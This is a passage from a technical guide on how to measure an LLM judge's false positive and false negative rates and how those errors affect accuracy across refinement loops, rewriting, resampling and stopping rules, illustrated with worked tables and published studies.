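Suppose a builder labels 200 answers drawn at random from the loop and compares the labels with the judge's verdicts.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 126 | 24 | 150 |
| Judge rejects | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| All | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The FPR is 24/60 = 0.40 and the FNR is 14/140 = 0.10, so Youden's J is 1 − 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.50. The judge is correct on 162 of the 200 answers, an accuracy of 81%. Of the 150 answers it accepts, 24 (16%) are wrong.

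The FPR estimate is uncertain because it uses only 60 of the labels, and its 95% confidence interval is about 0.29 to 0.53. The FNR estimate uses 140 labels, and its interval is 0.06 to 0.16. Estimating an FPR near 0.40 to within 5 percentage points would take about 370 wrong answers. If 30% of answers are wrong, that means labelling more than 1,200 answers.

Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends 30 to 50 human-rated examples. That may be enough to expose a badly written rubric. But 50 answers from this loop would include about 15 wrong ones, and if the judge accepted 6 of them, the interval for the FPR would run from 0.20 to 0.64.

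A sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers must be weighted by how often the judge accepts and rejects. Such a sample is useful because wrong answers are easier to find among the rejected ones. With 100 of each, it would contain 16 wrong answers that the judge accepted and 72 that it rejected. Without weighting, the FPR would appear to be 16/88 = 18%, less than half the real figure. The judge usually accepts 75% of answers, and 16% of those are wrong, so wrong answers that it accepts make up 12% of all answers. It rejects the other 25%, and 72% of those are wrong, so wrong answers that it rejects make up 18%. The weighted FPR is 12/(12 + 18) = 40%.

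If the same judge is given harder questions, so that only 60 of the 200 answers are right, it accepts 54 of those and 56 of the 140 wrong ones. Its error rates haven't changed, but 51% of the answers it accepts are now wrong because the base rate, the share of answers that were right before the judge saw them, is lower. To decide whether to trust an accepted answer, a user needs to know the base rate as well as the judge's error rates.

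A refinement loop lowers the base rate of correct answers as it runs, because accepted answers leave the loop. In the first example, 36 of the 50 answers sent for rewriting are wrong, or 72%. Unless the rewrites fix many of them, an acceptance in the second round is less likely to be right than one in the first. When wrong answers are rare, rejections are less likely to be right, which is partly why so few of MagicSchool's original flags were correct.

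### Labelling the rewrites and the critiques

The repair and damage rates require two labels for each answer, one before the rewrite and one after. Wu and colleagues used up to 300 such pairs from the first round of rewriting, and they had the generator rewrite every answer, including those the judge accepted. Ordinary logs contain rewrites only of rejected answers, which aren't a random sample of all answers.

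Suppose the builder does the same with the 200 answers. If 18 of the 60 wrong answers become right, the repair rate α is 18/60 = 0.30, with an interval of 0.20 to 0.43. If 7 of the 140 right answers become wrong, the damage rate β is 7/140 = 0.05, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.10.

That damage rate may be too low. Most of the 140 right answers come with a favorable critique, so the generator will probably leave them alone. In the running loop, the only right answers it rewrites are the 14 that the judge wrongly rejected, each with a mistaken critique. Wu and colleagues assume that the chance of damage doesn't depend on the verdict. If it does, the builder needs the damage rate among wrongly rejected answers, and should collect more of them because 14 are too few to estimate it.

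The repair rate can also depend on the judge. In Tanveer's test, Gemini repaired 22% of the wrong answers it had rejected itself, but 44% of those gpt-oss-20b had rejected. The two judges rejected different answers, so better critiques may not explain the whole gap. Still, a builder who changes the judge should measure the repair rate again.

The last thing to label is the critique. For each wrong answer that the judge rejected, the labeller writes down the real fault before reading the critique, then marks whether the critique names it. If it does so for 24 of the 36, then in the other 12 the generator gets a correct verdict but a critique that misses the real fault. Checking only the verdicts would not reveal this. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, found that a judge's verdicts can agree in more than 99% of repeated runs while its reasons vary.

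FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese account of a post on Netflix's engineering blog, describes how Netflix checks a judge's reasons as part of a working loop. One model writes a sentence explaining why a title might suit a viewer. A judge passes or fails the sentence and gives a reason, which the first model can use to rewrite it. Human raters have written reasons for failing a set of sentences, and a third model, the "meta-judge", compares the judge's reasons with theirs. When the judge is wrong, another model proposes new wording for the rubric, and a person must approve the change before it takes effect.

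People at Netflix also rescore about 300 items a week and retune the judge if it has drifted. A sample of that size can reveal a sudden change but is too small to measure an error rate precisely. If 10% of the items were bad, the sample would contain 30 bad ones, and an FPR of 0.40 would have a confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.58. Pooling several weeks would narrow the interval, as long as the judge and the rubric stayed the same.

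### Figures that can hide a useless gate

A judge that accepts every answer has a J of 0 and is useless as a gate, but it can score well on several common measures. If 90% of the answers are right, its accuracy is 90%. The judge in the worked example would have an accuracy of only 87% on the same set, even though it catches 60% of wrong answers.

Google warned about this problem in its October 2026 guidance on auditing judges. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that a lenient judge can appear accurate when most of the test items are valid, and that Google recommends measures that correct for chance agreement. One such measure, Cohen's kappa, is 0 for the judge that accepts everything, so it exposes that judge. But kappa also changes with the base rate. The judge in the worked example has a kappa of 0.525 when 140 of the 200 answers are right and 0.404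 when 60 are, with the same FPR and FNR. Kappa is useful for spotting a bad judge, but predicting what a gate will do still requires both error rates.

A different weakness of correlation with human scores is that it doesn't depend on where the threshold falls. Suppose a judge's score out of 10 is always halfway between the expert's score and 10. The correlation is perfect, but if the experts consider 8 good enough and the gate also accepts at 8, it will accept every answer that the experts scored 6 or 7. Raising the gate to 9 would fix that, but no threshold would fix a judge that gives terrible answers a 2 and all the others a 9. The gate has to distinguish right answers from nearly right ones, which this judge can't do, yet its correlation may be high if the sample contains plenty of terrible answers.

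Agreement between runs shows even less, since a judge that accepts everything always agrees with itself. Google's guidance sensibly has teams score the same output several times and treat large swings as a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous, but consistent scores can still be wrong.

Majority voting over repeated runs has the same limit. If the judge in the example made its errors independently on each run, a majority vote over nine runs would lower the FPR from 0.40 to 0.27. If it accepted the same 24 wrong answers every time, the FPR would stay at 0.40 regardless of the number of runs. Real judges presumably fall between these cases.

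Google recommends comparing at least two different models, which helps only if they make different mistakes. In the Amazon research article *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) advises giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. A builder with labelled answers can test a second judge on the first judge's 24 false positives. If the second judge also has an FPR of 0.40 but its errors are independent of the first's, it should reject about 14 of them. If it rejects only 3 or 4, its agreement with the first judge adds little evidence that an answer is correct.

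The guidance also suggests a separate evaluator for each criterion, so that polished writing can't raise the score for factual accuracy. That should reduce false positives, but if an answer must pass every evaluator to get through the gate, their false negatives accumulate. The builder should therefore measure both error rates for the whole gate as well as for each evaluator.

### From the pass rate to the true share of right answers

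Once a builder knows the two error rates, the judge's pass rate on unlabelled answers gives an estimate of how many are right. Let Q be the true share of right answers and A the share that the judge accepts. The accepted answers consist of the right ones that the judge passes and the wrong ones that it fails to catch:

A = Q(1 − FNR) + (1 − Q)FPR = FPR + Q(1 − FPR − FNR).

Solving for Q gives

Q = (A − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR).

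The denominator is J. In the worked example, the judge accepts 150 of 200 answers, so A is 0.75 and Q = (0.75 − 0.40)/0.50 = 0.70. This matches the 140 right answers because the error rates came from the same sample. The formula becomes useful on later, unlabelled answers. If the judge accepts 65% of the next few thousand, the estimate is (0.65 − 0.40)/0.50 = 0.50. A 10-point fall in the pass rate therefore means a 20-point fall in the estimated share of right answers.

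Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They also showed that an uncorrected pass rate is too high when Q is below FPR/(FPR + FNR) and too low when Q is above it. For the judge in the example, the crossover is at 0.80, so the pass rate overstates accuracy in any loop where fewer than 80% of answers are right.

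The estimate is less precise than it looks, because the error rates are themselves estimates. In the notation used here, the variance that Lee and colleagues derive is

Var(Q) ≈ [A(1 − A)/n + (1 − Q)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + Q² · FNR(1 − FNR)/m₁] / J²,

where n is the number of unlabelled answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled wrong and right ones. More unlabelled answers shrink only the first term. With the 200 labels above and an unlimited supply of new answers, 75% of which the judge accepts, the 95% interval for Q still runs from about 0.60 to 0.80. The 200 labels alone give a narrower interval, 0.63 to 0.76, for the batch they came from. So there is no point in correcting the pass rate on a batch that someone has labelled at random. The correction is for batches that nobody has labelled.

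Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels, split evenly between right and wrong answers, produce an interval shorter than 0.1. The example is a poor guide to how many labels a builder needs, because its pass rate and FPR are both 0.3, which makes the estimate of Q zero, and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. Their advice on dividing the labels is more widely useful. They start with about 10 right and 10 wrong answers to get rough error rates, then choose how many more of each to label to shorten the interval.

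*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) states that the formula requires a nonzero J. Because the formula divides by J, a small value also magnifies every error in the inputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how inaccurate the results can be when someone measures a judge's error rates once and reuses them for different generators.

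Fiedler compared answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate on biology questions, but the raw verdicts of two judges put it 12 to 13 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with shared error rates widened this false gap to 33 points for one judge and 22 for the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. This happened because both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, where their J was 0.09 and 0.18, than Qwen's, where it was 0.38 and 0.53.

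A similar mistake can easily happen inside a refinement loop, even with a single generator, because rewritten drafts may have drifted toward whatever the judge overrates. Suppose 70% of answers are right both before and after the loop, but the FPR rises from 0.40 on first drafts to 0.50 on final ones. The pass rate rises from 75% to 78%. Correcting both figures with the first-draft error rates gives 70% and 76%, so the correction turns a false gain of 3 points into one of 6. Anyone reporting how much a loop improves answers should therefore label samples of both first and final drafts and calculate separate error rates for each.

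Fiedler found that another method, PPI++, usually performed better. It starts from the share of right answers in a labelled sample of the generator's own output, then adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the unlabelled and labelled answers. The fraction shrinks as J falls, so with a poor judge the estimate stays close to the one from the human labels alone. But the method relies on the labelled and unlabelled answers coming from the same population. With the 200 labels above and a later pass rate of 65%, it would estimate that about 64% of answers are right, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 50%. If the questions have become harder and the judge's error rates haven't changed, 50% is the better estimate. If the error rates may also have changed, neither figure is reliable without new labels.

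Fiedler recommends stating in published results whether the figures are corrected, and reporting both error rates and J with their confidence intervals. When J is low or differs clearly between the models compared, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking whichever estimator gives the best result.

### Estimating the rates without labels

Since labels are expensive, Wu and colleagues also tried to estimate a judge's error rates without them. They had the judge evaluate each answer 16 times and counted the acceptances. If the runs are independent, the counts follow binomial distributions, with an acceptance probability of 1 − FNR for right answers and FPR for wrong ones. For the judge in the worked example, right answers would get about 14 acceptances out of 16 and wrong ones about 6, so a chart of the counts would have two peaks.

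The expectation-maximisation algorithm then fits both humps at once. It starts with guesses for the two acceptance rates and the share of right answers. It calculates the probability that each answer belongs to the higher hump, uses those probabilities as weights to re-estimate the three numbers, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. The method assumes that the higher hump contains the right answers.

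The counts can't confirm that assumption. The algorithm finds two groups of answers that the judge treats differently, and those could just as well be long and short answers, or confident and hesitant ones. Even where the method works fairly well, it can be far off on the more important error, accepting wrong answers. On 300 answers to GSM8K problems, it estimated that the judge accepted 91% of right answers and 23% of wrong ones. The true figures were 88% and 49%, so the estimated FPR was less than half the real one.

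When J is close to zero, the two humps overlap almost completely. Llama 3 8B, judging its own answers, accepted 39% of the right ones and 36% of the wrong ones, for a J of 0.03. Its true FNR was 0.609. The algorithm estimated 0.27 from 120 answers and 0.077 from 300, so more data made the estimate worse. Wu and colleagues explain that many pairs of rates fit such counts almost equally well, and that extra data only makes the algorithm settle more firmly on a wrong pair. A version that let the acceptance chance vary from answer to answer estimated 0.620 from 120 answers, but its estimate from 300 depended on the random starting point.

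An FNR of 0.077 would suggest that the judge rarely rejects right answers, when in fact it rejected most of them. The J that the algorithm reports can't be used to detect this failure, because it comes from the same faulty fit. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend checking on labelled answers whether the judge accepts right ones more often than wrong ones. In the worked example, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the interval for J is about 0.37 to 0.63, clearly above zero. When Mistral Large judged Gemma's biology answers in Fiedler's study, the interval ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so Mistral Large's verdicts may have carried no information about correctness.

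Unlabelled votes are still useful after a judge has passed that check. If the pattern of counts shifts while the questions stay similar, either the answers or the judge has changed, perhaps because a vendor has updated a model. The counts can't show which, so the next step is to label a new sample.

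## Calculating what the errors do over several rounds

A builder who has measured the judge's two error rates and the generator's repair and damage rates can estimate with a short calculation whether another round will leave more or fewer answers right. The easiest way is to start with a loop that ignores the judge, then add the judge as a gate.

### If the generator rewrites every answer

Let Q be the share of answers that are right before a rewrite. A right answer stays right with probability 1 − β, and a wrong one becomes right with probability α, so the share right afterwards is

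Q′ = Q(1 − β) + (1 − Q)α.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are right, α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. The first rewrite breaks 140 right answers and repairs 90 wrong ones, which leaves 650 right. The second breaks 130 and repairs 105, which leaves 625. The losses shrink and the repairs grow until they balance at

Q = α/(α + β) = 0.3/0.5 = 0.60.

Each rewrite multiplies the distance from this level by 1 − α − β, which is 0.5 here. The level doesn't depend on the starting point, so a generator that began with 30% of its answers right would rise toward 60%, while one that began with 70% right would fall toward it.

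Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this recursion and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. In each of five rounds, they gave the model its latest answer and asked the question again, without a judge. The curves they predicted from rates measured over a single round closely matched the later rounds. Changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy. They call this final level an upper bound, but that is true only for loops that start below it, because accuracy falls towards it in loops that start above.

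Published repair and damage rates therefore give a rough break-even accuracy for each method. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026), the Self-Refine method repaired 17.3% of wrong answers and spoiled 4.5% of right ones, so accuracy rose from 42.2% to 50.3%. The break-even accuracy at those rates is 0.173/(0.173 + 0.045), or 79%. *AMTFV* (2026) reports that an earlier method, ProgCo, repaired 9.4% and spoiled 3.7%, which gives a break-even accuracy of 72%. Its own method repaired 18.4% and spoiled 2.8%, which gives 87%. A generator that gets 90% of its answers right would lose accuracy under all three methods if the same rates applied, but they may not, since a stronger generator probably spoils fewer right answers.

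### Adding the judge's verdict

With a gate, the generator rewrites only the answers that the judge rejects. A rewrite adds a right answer when the old answer was wrong (probability 1 − Q), the judge rejected it (1 − FPR) and the repair succeeded (α). It removes a right answer when the old one was right (Q), the judge rejected it anyway (FNR) and the rewrite broke it (β). Nothing else changes the count, so a rewriting step helps only if

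(1 − Q)(1 − FPR)α > Q · FNR · β.

The judge's false positive rate (FPR) affects only wrong answers, and its false negative rate (FNR) affects only right ones. If the FPR falls, the judge sends more wrong answers to the generator, which helps only if the generator can repair them. Lowering the FNR spares more right answers from being rewritten, which matters only if rewriting would have broken them.

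*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) derives the same balance and checks it against a measured result. On questions about molecular formulas, 22% of the model's claims were wrong, the verifier caught 82% of those, and the generator repaired 97% of the ones it caught. With negligible damage, the formula predicts that 4.5% of claims would remain wrong after correction, and the measured figure was about 4%. The repair rate was high because the program gave the generator the correct reference value, which an ordinary critique can't do.

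### A lenient judge and a strict judge

The next two examples each start with 700 right answers out of 1,000 and allow three judgements and two rewrites. The lenient judge has an FPR of 0.4 and an FNR of 0.1, and the generator's repair and damage rates are 0.3 and 0.2, as before.

| Lenient judge | Right answers judged | Wrong answers judged | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
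|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 700 | 300 | 630 | 120 | 84% |
| After one rewrite | 110 | 140 | 99 | 56 | 64% |
| After two rewrites | 34 | 61 | 31 | 24 | 56% |
| Total | | | 760 | 200 | 79% |

The judge rejects 70 right and 180 wrong first drafts. When the generator rewrites them, 56 of the 70 stay right and 54 of the 180 become right, which gives the 110 right answers in the second row. After the third judgement, 40 answers haven't passed, and only 3 of them are right. If the loop returns them anyway, 763 answers are right, up from 700. Without the gate, rewriting every answer twice would have lowered the number to 625.

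False positives limit how many right answers the loop can produce. With unlimited rounds, it would finish with about 781 right answers, because the judge would accept wrong answers in the other 219 cases. If the FPR were zero, every answer would eventually be right, assuming the repair rate never falls. With at most two rewrites, halving the FPR would raise the number of right answers from 763 to 799, while halving the FNR would raise it only to 770.

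The strict judge has an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.5. Its generator is also worse at rewriting, with a repair rate of 0.1 and a damage rate of 0.5.

| Strict judge | Right answers judged | Wrong answers judged | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 700 | 300 | 350 | 30 | 92% |
| After one rewrite | 202 | 418 | 101 | 42 | 71% |
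| After two rewrites | 88 | 389 | 44 | 39 | 53% |
| Total | | | 495 | 111 | 82% |

Another 394 answers never pass, and 44 of them are right. If the loop returns the last version of each, 539 answers are right in total, 161 fewer than with no refinement. An accepted answer is still slightly more likely to be right than under the lenient judge (82% against 79%), so a builder who checked only accepted answers would miss the drop.

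Nearly all the damage happens in the first rewrite, which breaks 175 right answers and repairs 27 wrong ones. Here the builder would gain more by lowering the FNR than the FPR, since halving the FNR would raise the final number of right answers from 539 to 655, while halving the FPR would raise it only to 544.

The two examples differ in both the judge and the quality of the rewriting. To separate these effects, the next table shows how the first rewrite changes the number of right answers for each combination of judge and rewriting quality.

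| | Repair rate 0.3, damage rate 0.2 | Repair rate 0.1, damage rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | +40 | −17 |
| Strict judge | +11 | −148 |

Both judges do harm with the worse generator, but neither does with the better one. The lenient judge does much less harm because it accepts most right answers. The effect of a judge's strictness therefore depends on the generator. With the worse generator, the strict judge would break even only at a damage rate of about 8%.

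### How wrong acceptances build up

When a question is too hard for the generator, every version of the answer is wrong, and each judgement gives the judge another chance to accept one. If the judge's errors are independent from round to round, the chance that it accepts a wrong answer within n judgements is 1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ.

| FPR | 1 judgement | 3 judgements | 5 judgements | 10 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
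| 0.05 | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 78% | 92% | 99% |

*Verification Mirage* (2026) measured this accumulation in a five-turn loop that answered questions about medical images. By the last turn, the ordinary verifier had falsely accepted 87.7% of the initially wrong answers, averaged over six models and several datasets. An improved verifier, MirageCheck, cut this to 42.7%. Constant per-turn FPRs of about 0.34 and 0.11 would produce those totals if errors were independent and the generator repaired nothing. MirageCheck mainly stopped false approvals from making the first mistake final, and didn't bring large gains from repeated correction.

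The same process makes late acceptances less trustworthy, as the human checks by Rao and colleagues showed. Their explanation starts with a question on which only one attempt in N passes the judge. For a judge that never rejects a right answer, the share of those passing attempts that are wrong works out as

FPR(N − 1)/(1 − FPR).

With an FPR of 0.1, this is 11% when half of attempts pass, 33% when a quarter pass, and 78% when an eighth pass. The last column of each of the two 1,000-answer tables shows the same decline in a loop that rewrites answers.

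### Why the acceptance rate can rise while the share right falls

If the judge evaluates every current version, its acceptance rate is A = FPR + J·Q. When J is positive, A and Q rise and fall together unless the error rates change.

Suppose the share of correct answers falls from 0.70 to 0.60 over several rounds. As the rewrites pick up features that the judge overrates, the FPR rises from 0.40 to 0.65, while the FNR stays at 0.10. J therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.25. The acceptance rate rises from 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 75% to 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 80%, so a dashboard that tracks only acceptances would show improvement even though fewer answers are correct.

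A running total of accepted answers is even more misleading, because it can only go up. With constant error rates, the strict judge's total rises from 380 to 523 to 606 while the number of right answers falls from 700 to 552 to 539.

Wu and colleagues give an example in which a correct answer was revised into a wrong one that the judge accepted more often. The problem involves a fee for every 10 minutes of use, and the generator correctly calculated a total of $75. The judge accepted this answer in only four of eight judgements, so it went back for rewriting. The researchers had deliberately changed 10 minutes to 17 in the generator's copy of the problem, and the generator changed its answer to $40. The judge still had the original problem, but it accepted the wrong answer in six of eight judgements.

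In that test, a rewrite made a right answer wrong at some point in 55% of the 500 problems. The judge accepted 24% of those damaged versions in a majority of its eight judgements. If the judgements were independent, the judge's measured FPR of 0.364 would produce such a majority only about 12% of the time, so either the judge repeated its mistakes or the damaged answers were unusually convincing.

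### What happened in measured loops

Wu and colleagues also ran loops that rewrote every answer in every round, in eight settings. The share of correct answers fell steadily in six settings, barely changed in one and rose in one. All eight used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Four of the six declines came from stress tests in which the generator received a corrupted copy of the problem, as in the example above, so a competent rewrite would often turn a right answer into a wrong one. Because these results show what a loop can do when something is broken, they don't show how often ordinary loops decline.

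The next table tests the recursion on seven of the settings. The predictions assume that the repair and damage rates from the first round stay fixed.

| Setting | α | β | First drafts right | Predicted after five rewrites | Measured after five rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.423 | 0.020 | 0.740 | 0.94 | 0.875 |
| Corrupted problem, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.320 | 0.786 | 0.700 | 0.29 | 0.116 |
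| Corrupted problem, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.000 | 0.909 | 0.875 | 0.00 | 0.075 |
| Corrupted problem, Mistral 7B | 0.014 | 0.862 | 0.507 | 0.02 | 0.047 |
| Corrupted problem, Llama 3 8B | 0.051 | 0.938 | 0.803 | 0.05 | 0.057 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.020 | 0.617 | 0.798 | 0.04 | 0.150 |
| Single tool calls, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.147 | 0.615 | 0.812 | 0.19 | 0.372 |

The recursion predicts the direction of change correctly every time, but its prediction of the final share of correct answers is off by up to 18 points. In the remaining setting, multi-turn tool use, the false positive and false negative rates were both below 0.05, and the share of correct answers barely changed.

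In a separate run, Wu and colleagues limited the first drafts to 256 tokens, which cut some solutions short, and 45% of the 300 answers were right. Two rewrites completed the unfinished solutions and raised the share to 87%. From round 3 on, the researchers corrupted the generator's copy of the problem, and by round 6 only 12% of the answers were right. If the rates are fixed and add up to less than 1, the share of right answers in a loop that rewrites everything can only rise or only fall. A rise followed by a fall is therefore a sign that something changed partway through, such as the prompt growing too long or losing part of the task.

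A judge's accuracy makes no difference if the loop rewrites every answer whatever the verdict. In one test on GSM8K, the loop did this with a judge that had a J of 0.805, and the share of correct answers fell from 0.727 to 0.097. The MATH-500 setting, where the judge had an FPR of 0.109 and an FNR of 0.118, suggests how much a gate that let the loop rewrite only rejected answers would have helped. Rewriting every answer there lowers accuracy by about 49 points in the first round, while the inequality predicts a loss of about 5 points with the gate. Accuracy would still fall because, with a damage rate of 0.617 and a repair rate of 0.02, even this judge's few wrong rejections would ruin more answers than the repairs would fix.

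### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the rates stay fixed, but repair rates usually fall as the loop runs because the generator fixes the easy errors first. In the ordinary Qwen2.5-3B loop, the repair rate dropped from 0.415 in the first round to 0.032 in the fifth, which explains why the loop stopped short of its predicted 94%. The judge can get worse too. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), as models repeatedly checked and corrected their own answers, they flagged more of the wrong ones but recognised fewer of the right ones, and they ended up breaking more answers than they fixed. Both changes make later rounds worse than the calculation predicts.

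Damage rates can also fall, which has the opposite effect. An answer that is still right after several rewrites is probably to an easy question, so the next rewrite is less likely to make it wrong. This may be why 15% of the MATH-500 answers were still right after five rewrites, although the recursion predicted 4%.

A judge's errors over several rounds are not independent, because a judge that has misread an answer once will often misread the next version in the same way. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight LLM judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. On average, a judge accepted about half of the answers. Six or more judges accepted the same wrong answer a third of the time, compared with about 15% if their errors had been independent.

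False positives that repeat on the same questions raise the final number of right answers, while repeated false negatives lower it. Suppose the lenient judge accepts any wrong answer on 40% of questions and none on the rest. Its average FPR is still 0.4, but the final number of right answers rises from 763 to 778 because the judge never accepts a wrong answer to the other 60%, however many rounds there are. The accumulation table overstates the risk for the same reason. If the strict judge always rejects right answers to the same half of the questions, those answers go back for rewriting every round, and the final number falls from 539 to 495.

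The calculation uses one damage rate for all right answers, regardless of what the critique says. If a mistaken critique makes damage more likely, a gated loop will lose more right answers than predicted.

The calculation treats each answer as either right or wrong. If a long report contains five errors, a rewrite that fixes four of them counts as no repair. The calculation therefore understates the progress of early rounds, and the repair rate may rise later, when answers have only one error left. It also doesn't count changes that leave an answer right but make it harder to read.

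### Drawing a fresh answer instead of rewriting

A loop can also discard a rejected answer and have the generator start again without seeing it. A false negative then can't lead to damage in the same way, because the next answer doesn't build on the rejected one. If every attempt has the same chance Q of being right and the loop continues until the judge accepts, the chance that the accepted answer is right is

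Q(1 − FNR)/[Q(1 − FNR) + (1 − Q)FPR],

as Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *ROC-n-reroll*. The denominator is the acceptance rate A, and the average number of attempts is 1/A. The lenient judge would reach 84% with 1.3 attempts per question, and the strict judge 92% with 2.6.

The gain over a single attempt is Q(1 − Q)J/A, rearranged from a result in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025). Under these assumptions, fresh attempts can't lower accuracy as long as J is positive. Rewriting can lower accuracy even when J is positive, because its effect also depends on the repair and damage rates.

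Even with fresh attempts, accuracy has a limit. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed HumanEval's ordinary unit tests, then checked that program with a much larger set of tests. However many attempts a model made, its accuracy could not exceed the share of its passing programs that were actually correct. For some weaker models, that limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy with one attempt.

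They also gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even if making attempts carried no penalty. The models solved easy tasks early, so later acceptances came mostly from hard tasks, where wrong programs were more likely to be accepted. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero attempts.

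Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. Iyengar found that the FPR of the same kind of tests was higher for stronger models, rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both can be true because the first measure is a share of passing programs and the FPR is a share of wrong programs. A strong model writes few wrong programs, but those are harder for the tests to catch. Upgrading the generator is therefore likely to bring more right answers and a higher FPR, so these formulas need a newly measured rate.

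False negatives matter less when the number of attempts is unlimited, but they still matter when there are only a few. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Iyengar found that filtering a single attempt through an LLM judge lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%. The judge rejected some correct patches, and there was no second attempt to replace them.

Making the judge stricter doesn't always raise the accuracy that repeated attempts can reach. Dorner and colleagues show that this limit depends on how much more often the judge gives its highest scores to right answers than to wrong ones. Two judges can bring the same gains over the first few attempts and different gains later, so a good result with three attempts doesn't predict the result with thirty.

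In the 1,000-answer examples, fresh attempts would produce more right answers than rewriting. With at most three attempts per question, and the last one returned if none passes, there would be 831 right answers with the lenient judge and 836 with the strict judge, compared with 763 and 539 for rewriting. But the figures for fresh attempts assume that every question has the same 70% chance of a right answer, and real questions vary. Iyengar reports that Llama 3 8B solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer to 96% of them, but the actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

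At the opposite extreme, the generator always gets 700 of the questions right and always gets the other 300 wrong, so with fresh attempts the total stays at 700 with either judge. The true result should fall between these extremes if the judge's error rates are the same on every question. With the strict judge, fresh attempts beat rewriting even in the worst case, by 700 to 539. With the lenient judge, rewriting gets 763 right and fresh attempts get between 700 and 831, so the better choice depends on how often the generator would correctly answer a question on another try after getting it wrong. A builder can find out by generating a few fresh answers to the missed questions and comparing the share that are right with the repair rate.

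## Choosing when to stop and which version to keep

A refinement loop needs one rule for when to stop rewriting and another for which version to return. Many loops return whatever version they stopped on. Storing every version takes almost no space, and a bad rewrite then does lasting harm only if the program chooses it at the end.

### Fixed rounds and first acceptance

The simplest loop rewrites a fixed number of times, whatever the judge's verdict. Judging errors can't change when it stops, so the outcome depends on the repair and damage rates. In the loops that Wu and colleagues measured, five rewrites by the same small model helped in the ordinary setting but did great harm when the generator received a corrupted copy of each problem, where the first rewrite alone cut the share of right answers from 70.0% to 24.6%. The number of rounds that works in one loop is therefore a poor guide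 for another. Every loop still needs a limit in case the judge never accepts an answer.

Anthropic's grading loop for agents, like Tzolov's weather program, stops at the first acceptance or at a round limit. This rule keeps any right answer that the judge accepts. It doesn't prevent false positives, which build up over the rounds, or the damage that can follow a false negative. It therefore suits a judge with a low FPR and a generator with a low damage rate.

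Refining an answer further after the judge accepts it can lower accuracy. On the corrupted problems, Wu and colleagues had the judge vote eight times on each version. Returning the first version to win a majority gave the right answer 69.0% of the time, compared with 50.4% for running all five rounds and returning the last version to win a majority.

### Asking the judge to vote

When the judge votes several times on the same version, the gate can require few or many acceptances. The next table shows how this choice affects the two judges from the earlier examples, one lenient (FPR 0.4, FNR 0.1) and one strict (FPR 0.1, FNR 0.5). It assumes a judge's errors are independent from run to run.

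| Acceptances required | Lenient judge: wrong answers accepted | Lenient judge: right answers rejected | Strict judge: wrong answers accepted | Strict judge: right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 40% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| At least 1 of 3 | 78% | 0.1% | 27% | 12.5% |
| At least 2 of 3 | 35% | 3% | 3% | 50% |
| 3 of 3 | 6% | 27% | 0.1% | 87.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 1% | 41% | 0.001% | 97% |

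A majority vote corrects only occasional errors, so it nearly eliminates the lenient judge's false negatives but barely reduces its false positives. Requiring unanimous acceptance reduces false positives but makes false negatives much more common. MagicSchool's rule, which requires only one acceptance, has the opposite effect.

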